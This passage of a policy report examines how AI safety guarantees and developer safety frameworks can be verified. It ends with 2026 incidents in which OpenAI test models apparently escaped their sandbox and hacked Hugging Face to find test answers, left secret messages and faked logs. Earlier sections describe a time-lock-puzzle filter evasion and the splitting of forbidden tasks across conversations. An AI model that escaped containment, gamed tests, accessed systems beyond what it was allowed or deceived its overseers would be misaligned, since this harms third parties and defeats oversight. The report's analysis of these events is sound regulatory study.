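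Jones and colleagues try to predict such failures by extrapolation. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad answer, even if it hasn't yet produced one, whereas a test normally records only whether the answer was bad. After a mathematical transformation, the ten highest probabilities lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extending that line gives a forecast for many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt.

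Other researchers reduce the number of tests by looking where failures are likely. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes ten million random samples. They found that failures cluster. For example, 82% of one model's mistakes on a maths problem about juggling balls occurred when a particular fraction in the problem was 2/7. By sampling such cases more often and correcting for the oversampling, they needed up to 156 times fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar correction to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt. Its method samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

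These methods make testing much more efficient, but they all require a definition of what people will ask. Kim and colleagues had one because they generated every variant of each maths problem from a template and knew the right answers. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, found that the estimated probability of a rare behaviour varied substantially with the set of prompts they chose. They warn readers not to treat their figures as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

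### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A model's error rate when writing its own statements is at least about twice its error rate when sorting true statements from false ones in an even mixture. This is the best-known result in the area, and it is more limited than the claim that false answers are mathematically unavoidable, which companies sometimes use to argue that no law should demand true ones.

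The theorem gives a minimum error rate for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. Nobody can deduce a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so a model has little evidence for one that appears only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The result assumes a model that has learned only to predict words, before any later training, and whose probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its data. The model must also give an answer instead of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues deny that false answers are inevitable, because a system could answer from a fixed list of checked facts and decline everything else. So the theorem doesn't excuse a provider whose chatbot invents a paracetamol dose, since the provider could have made it decline or look the dose up.

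"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that false answers persist partly because of how the industry scores its tests. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that is only 20% sure of an answer still gains by guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 75% sure. A legislature that sets a minimum score for truthfulness would also have to decide whether to penalize wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance.

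Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that for any language model a computer can run, there is some question-and-answer function that the model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. The proof constructs the function so that it disagrees with each possible model on some inputs. It doesn't show that anyone would ask these questions, or how often the model would be wrong in practice.

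Similar results exist for filters. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses time-lock puzzles, a kind of encryption that anyone can open, but only after a fixed amount of step-by-step calculation. An attacker hides a request for a bomb recipe inside such a puzzle. The model has enough computing time to open it, but a filter with much less can't distinguish it from a puzzle that hides a request for a cake recipe, so the filter must block both or let both through.

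This proof relies on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography, and on the filter being much weaker than the model. It doesn't show that a filter will miss requests in plain words, which most people would use. A provider could also refuse all encrypted messages, and parents and students would lose little. The theorem does rule out an add-on filter that uses much less computing power than the model and stops every attack without also blocking harmless requests.

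*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) identifies a more practical limit. A user can split a forbidden task into individually harmless parts, ask about them in separate conversations, and combine the answers. A provider that perfectly checks each output against a rule would still miss this, because no single output breaks the rule.

### Can a mathematical proof replace the test?

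Engineers can sometimes prove that a program will never do a particular thing. Such a proof covers every input, including ones no tester would think of. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this to AI. The approach needs a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a proof of safety, or at least a proven limit on the probability of harm. A small, trustworthy program can then check the proof, so a regulator wouldn't have to trust the AI system or its developer.

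The idea works quite well for paracetamol. The provider could prevent the chatbot from stating any dose itself and have it call a separate calculator. The specification would cap each dose at a fixed number of milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A proof could show that the calculator meets this specification for every weight a child might have, and jailbreaking the chatbot would not change how the calculator works.

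But suppose a parent enters a child's weight as "22", meaning pounds, when the calculator expects kilograms. The child weighs 10 kilograms and gets 2.2 times the right dose. The proof is still correct, because it covers only the calculation and assumes that the parent enters the weight in kilograms. Dickson (2024) argues more generally in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof about the physical world can be no better than the model of the world behind it, and that nobody has a sufficiently accurate model of things like human bodies.

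Writing the specification is an even bigger obstacle for a general chatbot. An engineer can express "at most so many milligrams per kilogram" as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "doesn't encourage a child to harm themselves". The amount of work a proof takes used to be a strong objection too. It is weaker now that AI systems can write long proofs for a computer to check, but those systems still need a formal definition of the property they are proving.

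Supporters can reply that they only need to verify a gatekeeper, not the whole chatbot. The gatekeeper would control the chatbot's most dangerous actions, such as ordering DNA or changing the settings of a power station. This is a good argument for formal guarantees on those actions, but it offers little to a legislature that wants to regulate what a chatbot writes in conversation.

### Which properties can an inspector check?

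Whether a guarantee is workable depends heavily on the property that the law requires. This ranking starts with the easiest to check:

| Output property | How to check one output | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A required mark or notice is present | Software reads the file or the text | Very little, as long as nobody has altered the output |
| No long passage copied from a protected work | Software compares the output with a library of works | Works missing from the library, and close paraphrases |
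| No sexual image of a real person without consent | Software flags nudity and a person reviews it | Whether the person exists, and whether they consented |
| No expert help with a weapon | A specialist reads the answer | Whether the instructions would work, which nobody can safely try |
| No encouragement of self-harm | A trained reader judges the whole conversation | Tone, and what the user meant |
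| No discrimination | Testers compare answers to many matched prompts | Which differences are unjustified; one output rarely shows anything |
| Truth | Someone finds outside evidence for each claim | Disputed, outdated and unknowable facts |

Inspectors can verify properties at the top of the table without sampling. If ordinary software can check a property quickly and reliably, the provider can run the check on every output and withhold the ones that fail. An inspector can then read the software instead of estimating a failure rate from thousands of conversations. This works for checking that a picture carries a mark, but not necessarily for checking that the mark survives editing. It also works for the notices and time limits in California's law on children's chatbots.

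Software can check a picture for nudity but not for consent. A provider that therefore blocks all realistic nudity of identifiable people has replaced the legal criterion, nudity without consent, with a broader one that software can check.

Truth comes last because it covers so many kinds of claim. Software can check a sum and can usually establish whether a cited court case exists, but nobody can check a forecast of next year's house prices until next year. A legislature could regulate only a kind of claim that is easy to check, for example by requiring that any children's medicine dose a chatbot gives match an official table. An inspector could check every dose against that table, but this would miss other errors in the same answer, such as telling the parent that a stiff neck and a high fever are nothing to worry about.

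## Can anyone verify that a developer followed its process?

Process duties avoid the need to check every possible output, but compliance with them can also be hard to verify. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety framework, and a careful reader can judge whether its promises are precise enough for a breach to be identified. Finding out whether the developer kept them usually requires access to its internal records. It is even harder to show that keeping them made a disaster less likely, because the disasters these frameworks cover are so rare.

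### The case for management-based regulation

Coglianese and Crum argue for management-based regulation mainly by ruling out the alternatives. A regulator prescribing how to build a safe model would have to choose among designs, training methods and data sources, and a small change in any of these can alter the model's behaviour. A minimum test score works only for problems that the regulator can define and measure. Liability can cover problems that nobody predicted, but it applies only after the harm, and a court may struggle to decide whether to blame the developer, the data supplier, the company that adapted the model or the user.

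Management-based regulation makes the company responsible for finding risks and for continually checking and correcting its plan to manage them. The regulator can order audits and question managers about the documents they have assembled, without needing to understand each model as well as its developer does. Coglianese and Crum call this arguably the only strategy that can handle products as varied as AI models.

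In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum use a fatal accident to illustrate what an outside reviewer might add. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't recognize her as a pedestrian. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a reviewer who had read the company's safety plan might have asked for more night testing. This is a guess about one accident, but it shows the appeal of the approach, because legislators would not have needed to anticipate the danger to pedestrians at night.

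The approach assumes that companies can foresee what their products will do. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that this assumption weakens as AI systems begin to act on their own, because regulators have always relied on people who know the risks of an activity and can control them. Their paper, which Microsoft helped to fund, deals largely with companies that use AI, such as banks and online platforms. The objection means that an honest and complete plan can still miss the danger, but it applies at least as strongly to prescriptive rules, since a regulator is even less likely than the developer to predict a model's behaviour.

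Coglianese and Crum also warn that without continuing oversight, companies may "go through the motions" and write plans as a formality. Their case therefore depends on whether inspectors can tell a working plan from a formality.

### Four questions for an inspector

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help criminals break into computer networks. It could put either of these promises in its framework:

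- **Vague:** "We will carry out appropriate cybersecurity testing before major releases and apply safeguards as needed."
- **Precise:** "Before we release a new model, an outside firm will test it on 20 practice networks with its safeguards off. If it breaks into more than two, we will not release it until our filters block at least 99% of the 1,000 attack requests in our test file. The chief risk officer must sign the results before release."

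An inspector can ask four things about either promise, and each is harder to answer than the one before:

| Question | Evidence | Who can usually get it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the document exist? | The framework itself | Anyone, if the company has to publish it | The company shows it only to a regulator |
| Is it specific enough to break? | Its wording | Any careful reader | Readers disagree about what it means |
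| Did the company follow it? | Test logs, decision records, interviews with staff | A regulator or auditor with inside access | Missing or selective records |
| Did following it reduce the risk? | A comparison with what would have happened otherwise | Often nobody | Too few disasters to count |

The inspector can easily find both promises on the company's website, but it is hard to describe conduct that would clearly break the vague one. If the company ran one short test, it can call that appropriate, and if it ran none, it can say the release wasn't major. The company can break the precise promise in several ways, such as by releasing a model that broke into five networks with filters that block only 97% of attack requests. Even the precise promise has a gap, because the company decides whether a release is a "new model" or an update to an old one.

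To confirm the company's report that its model broke into two networks, the inspector needs the outside firm's log, proof that the firm tested the same version that the public received, and the number of times the firm ran the test. If the model has a 15% chance of breaking into each network, it will break into two or fewer in about 40% of tests. If the company orders three tests and files only the best result, it has about a 79% chance of having a genuine passing result to file.

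Finally, suppose the model broke into five networks and the company, as promised, improved its filters until they blocked 99% of the attack requests. A criminal who keeps trying may still get past them, and the practice networks may differ from real ones. To find out whether the promise reduced the risk, the inspector would have to compare the actual attacks with those that would have happened without the promise, but there is no record of the latter.

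### How specific are the real frameworks?

At least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers in July, found that three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had published none. A company may have a framework that it hasn't published. The EU's code, for example, has providers send the full document to the AI Office.

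*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by the research group SaferAI, is the most detailed study of what these documents promise. It scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting each other's best practices.

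The low scores come largely from vague wording, like that of the promise above. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such vagueness makes it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

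These percentages depend on strict criteria, which some of the same researchers had helped to design. The study also covers only written commitments, so a careful company with a badly written framework would score poorly. But the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, reached a similar judgement by giving evidence to seven experts, who graded companies' safety frameworks. The grades ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. According to the institute, the frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

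*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) sounds more encouraging. It searched the documents of more than a dozen companies and found relevant passages from at least five of them for most of the safety measures in a draft of the EU's code. It didn't set out to measure compliance, and a relevant passage may commit a company to very little. The finding is also compatible with SaferAI's scores, because the companies with relevant passages may differ from one measure to the next.

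Regulators can make some process duties more specific by explaining them. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* offered a detailed checklist for the measure that requires providers to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. An inspector can check whether a company has named someone for each of those four roles. The next measures are harder to check, particularly the one that requires providers to promote a "healthy risk culture".

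### When outsiders accuse a company of breaking its promises

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and looks for violations. Its case against xAI was fairly simple because xAI had published a numerical limit. In August 2025, xAI's framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to the group's own account (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*), xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. California couldn't have fined xAI for this under SB 53, because the law didn't take effect until the following January.

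Google's commitment was more open to interpretation. Its framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities" or a material increase in performance. In February 2026, it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. Outsiders couldn't check, because they could measure the mode's score but not see which model it ran on.

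The group's allegation against OpenAI could become the first real test of SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which serves as its safety framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking evaluations. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model's capability was High, but it couldn't rule that out, so it treated the model as High as a precaution.

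Within days, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken the law. It argued that a High rating in cybersecurity required special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said these safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in testing and that its internal experts agreed. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant.

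The two sides disagree about the wording and the facts. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. On the facts, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

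The Midas Project has the better argument about timing. When a company explains an ambiguous promise in the same document that announces a new model, it can choose the meaning that allows the release. But the ambiguity makes a violation harder to prove, because a court would have to settle what the framework required before considering whether OpenAI had complied. OpenAI's caution also weakened its position, because if it had declared that the model fell short of High, the Midas Project would have had to challenge that judgement first.

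California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding had become public by early December 2026. The argument resumed in July, after two newer OpenAI models had broken into another company. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, as saying that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy". He may be right, but a newer model's autonomy doesn't establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

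### What an auditor can establish

An auditor's conclusions depend heavily on what the company lets the auditor see. An auditor with only the company's documents can check whether they are consistent, such as whether the test log, the published result and the risk officer's signature in the invented example all agree. But the auditor can't tell whether the company ordered two earlier tests and left them out of the file.

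Outside access lets an auditor use the same product as customers, send it attack requests and measure how many the filters block. This is good evidence about the current product, but it doesn't show how the model behaved before release with its safeguards off, or how employees use models the company has never released. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

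Limited outside access may also distort research on compliance. The *International AI Safety Report* update cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting their models' weights from theft. This difference may partly reflect what the researchers could see, since anyone can look for a watermark but companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret.

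Inside access can include the model's internals, training records, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. An auditor could then look for the two missing tests in the records of computing power, since every test uses some, and ask engineers whether anyone had objected to the release. Even so, an audit today can't rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and only the highest would rule it out. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, and the top two aren't yet feasible. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that assess AI systems and would benefit from more auditing, which makes what they say about its limits more convincing.

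Audits also go out of date. A company may change its model, the surrounding software or its filters at any time, so an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to combine periodic reviews with automated monitoring, and to withdraw a conclusion when its assumptions no longer hold. The annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028 could miss many changes made between audits.

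A thorough audit can't make up for a weak framework either. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework alongside its voluntary policy. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because it requires so little. Gallagher proposes that someone other than the developer write the standards, as in American accounting, where an independent board sets the rules under a federal regulator's supervision.

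### Does following a plan make anyone safer?

Researchers have studied this question in other industries. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) examined laws in 14 US states that made factories review how they used toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce the risk. The laws didn't specify which methods a factory had to use or how far it had to cut its pollution. Because other states had no such laws, Bennear could estimate what would have happened without them. Coglianese and Crum cite the study as evidence that the planning laws reduced toxic air pollution. This evidence is fairly strong, although states that pass such laws may differ from the rest in other ways.

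*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in the timing and content of states' programmes, and it too found strong evidence that such programmes can affect toxic releases. Its working-paper version describes a problem that applies equally to AI. Researchers see the releases that factories report, so a lower figure could mean that a factory polluted less or just that it reported less. Closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

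Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett, which found that illnesses fell after a federal rule required juice producers to adopt safety plans similar to those of the meat plants.

These results show that management-based regulation can work, but it would be very hard to repeat the studies for AI frameworks. Pollution and food poisoning are common enough to count, while the frameworks mainly concern events that could kill dozens of people or cause a billion dollars of damage. If such an event had a 2% chance of happening each year, and good frameworks cut that to 1%, ten years without a disaster would be 82% likely without the frameworks and 90% likely with them. A regulator could therefore learn almost nothing from ten quiet years about whether the frameworks had worked.

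Regulators also lack a good comparison group. Bennear could compare factories in different states, but SB 53 covers all the large American developers that do business in California. Regulators will have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often safeguards stop attacks in realistic tests. They will then face the difficulties of testing outputs again, even though the law requires only a process.

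### Box-ticking and the value of records

The usual objection to process rules is that companies will produce the paperwork and change nothing else. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar pattern in how American employers responded to civil rights law. The statutes banned discrimination but left employers uncertain about what they had to do, so many set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Judges came to treat these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. If courts did the same with safety frameworks, a weak framework could be worse than none, because a careless developer could use it as a defence.

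Supporters of process duties can reply that even routine paperwork makes it easier to hold a company liable later. Someone who sues for negligence usually has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, and Coglianese and Crum note that this is hard when a model's behaviour defies human intuition. A log of the model breaking into five practice networks would be strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable, but the company might never have created that log without a duty to test.

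How well anyone can verify that a developer followed its process depends on what records the developer must keep. Under California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, a developer that redacts a published safety document must generally describe and justify the redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years. The redacted material may not include raw test logs, and if a harm comes to light after five years, the developer may have lawfully destroyed that material too.

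Whether anyone can verify that a company kept its promise also depends partly on how the original promise was worded. A company that kept the precise promise would have an outside firm's log, a score for each network and a dated signature, while one that kept the vague promise might have only a manager's email saying that the testing had been appropriate.

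## How did the rules work when AI models broke into real companies in 2026?

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to California officials, the state's AI law didn't require OpenAI to report this, and lawyers still disagree about whether the EU AI Act applied. California sued OpenAI in November under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance.

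### The break-ins

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and a more capable unreleased one. The models broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers instead of solving it.

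About 700 agents (copies of the models working without human direction) took part in the attack, according to Mission Local's account of an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. California says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

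Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself. On 16 July it announced the break-in and said it had reported it to law enforcement, but it did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests, and by 9 September it had disclosed a fourth case. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly but found no attempt at concealment.

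### Which duties covered models still in testing?

California's SB 53 was already in force, including its rule on reporting critical safety incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives those reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena show why the threshold is so hard to meet. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers. Arnold and Llerena considered it arguable that the agents had used deception and had done so outside a test designed to provoke it. They thought the hardest condition to satisfy would be a materially higher catastrophic risk.

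KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that California's law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, which covers only tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack.

The case that the agents were deceptive has also become stronger. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, about two weeks after Snow gave his answer, METR reported that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The state would still have to show a higher risk of catastrophe, and the emergency office has since said that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

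Lawmakers had deliberately narrowed this rule. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. The same amendments let developers keep their risk assessments of internal use out of public view if they give the emergency office a confidential summary. OpenAI therefore had duties about models it hadn't released, including following its own safety framework, but outsiders can't see much of the evidence.

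Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he has a reasonable case. The bill's final text would have required a report when a model acted autonomously in a way that nobody had requested and that demonstrably increased the risk of a disaster. The state would have had to prove the increased risk, but not deception.

In Europe, the dispute is about Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the attack outside the Act's reporting rules. DIGITAL SME, a trade body for smaller technology firms, points out that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents.

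DIGITAL SME's argument holds for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for the unreleased model. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and an accidental escape probably isn't one. A regulator might have to work out which model did what, which would be difficult when hundreds of agents were working together.

### Who told the regulators?

| Who received the information | What they received | When | Was there a legal duty to provide it? |
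|---|---|---|---|
| The public | OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face | 21 July | No clear duty |
| California's emergency office | No report that the office considered compulsory | – | No, according to the office |
| European Commission | Private briefings from OpenAI and Anthropic | Before the incidents became public, according to a Commission official | Disputed |
| European Commission | OpenAI's incident report on a hijacked German website | Undisclosed | Probably, under Article 55 |
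| California's attorney general | OpenAI's answers to subpoenas | After 30 September | Yes |

Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. According to Euronext, a Commission official told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally" before the incidents became public, but didn't say how far in advance. The two accounts may be compatible if Benifei didn't know about the private briefings. Euractiv links to a story about OpenAI notifying the EU "under AI Act", so at least one of the briefings may have been a formal report.

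The German case is a clearer example of a legal report. In May, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but wouldn't say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI filed it in time.

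### What California alleges

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. No court had ruled on his allegations by early December.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law. The title page and opening paragraphs don't cite SB 53, and neither does the description of the claims in Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

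SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because breaking another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which would be a breach of SB 53 if he means the published safety framework. But the opening paragraphs don't specify which policies he means, and a company can have many that aren't in its framework.

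Bonta mainly accuses OpenAI of carelessness. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising strict control over its experiments. He says the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The damage to Hugging Face is mainly evidence for these accusations, while the nuisance claim depends on a continuing danger to the public.

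California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants restitution, any profits from the practices, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted one violation for each customer OpenAI had misled, a million such customers would mean penalties of $2.5 billion per defendant.

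OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The company says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also describes most of the incidents as low-severity, with little or no impact (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026).

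The independent report by METR and Redwood Research provides little evidence for or against the charge of carelessness. Mission Local reports that the investigators looked at only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how effectively it responded.

### The European Commission's questions

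In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the break-ins. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the Commission found them insufficient, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November it asked for more information. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

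On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. This approach has some appeal, because a provider's assessment of a released model should arguably cover what the model might do in the provider's own tests. It is weaker for a model the provider has never released.

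Benifei used the attack to argue that the AI Office should use its powers more actively. The Office couldn't have imposed a fine in July, because its power to do so began on 2 August. His criticism is stronger for the four months since then, in which the Commission has asked several rounds of questions but announced no findings.

### Three duties applied to the same facts

The comparison below is analysis. It uses three invented rules, and no court has considered any of them.

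| Invented rule | Kind of duty | What a regulator would have to prove | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A developer's models must not enter anyone else's computers without permission." | Outcome guarantee | The models got in, and the owner hadn't allowed it | OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that this happened |
| "A developer must take reasonable measures to contain its models during tests." | Best-efforts duty | A reasonable measure that the developer failed to take | California's allegations and the companies' own accounts |
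| "A developer must follow its safety framework and report every loss of control within 15 days of discovering it." | Process duty | A broken commitment, or a late or missing report | Mostly in the companies' records |

Under the outcome guarantee, the regulator could have proved its case on 21 July using OpenAI's announcement. Unauthorised access is far easier to prove than false medical advice, because a computer's owner knows whom they have authorised to use it. But someone has to notice the break-in and trace it. Hugging Face couldn't identify its attacker, and the public didn't learn about the agents' takeover of the German wiki until months later.

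Existing law comes close to such a guarantee but doesn't provide one. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. The law generally covers people who knowingly access a computer without permission, so the nonprofit has to prove knowledge as well as the break-in.

Under the best-efforts duty, a regulator would probably start by asking why the tests continued after the irregular activity in May. It could also point out that OpenAI later built more isolated test environments and tightened restrictions on internet access. These improvements show that better safeguards were possible, but they don't prove that the earlier ones were unreasonable.

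OpenAI could answer that its models exploited a previously unknown software flaw. This is a fair defence of the barrier that failed, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI, by its own account, realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI could also point out that other labs had similar incidents, but that defence is weaker because a whole industry can be careless. Anthropic might even have more trouble than OpenAI defending itself under this duty, because checking whether a test is connected to the internet is a fairly basic precaution.

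Under the process duty, the regulator would start with what the company promised in its framework about internal tests. If the company promised that an employee would review every security alert within an hour, the regulator could use the alert log to prove a breach of the duty even if no agent had escaped.

The hypothetical reporting rule is much broader than SB 53's, and would have let the state compare OpenAI's internal list of incidents with the reports the company had filed. The state and OpenAI would still have to agree on what counts as a loss of control. The rule would also share a problem with SB 53, because the 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that monitors its tests badly therefore gets more time to report it.

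## What does each kind of duty lead developers to do?

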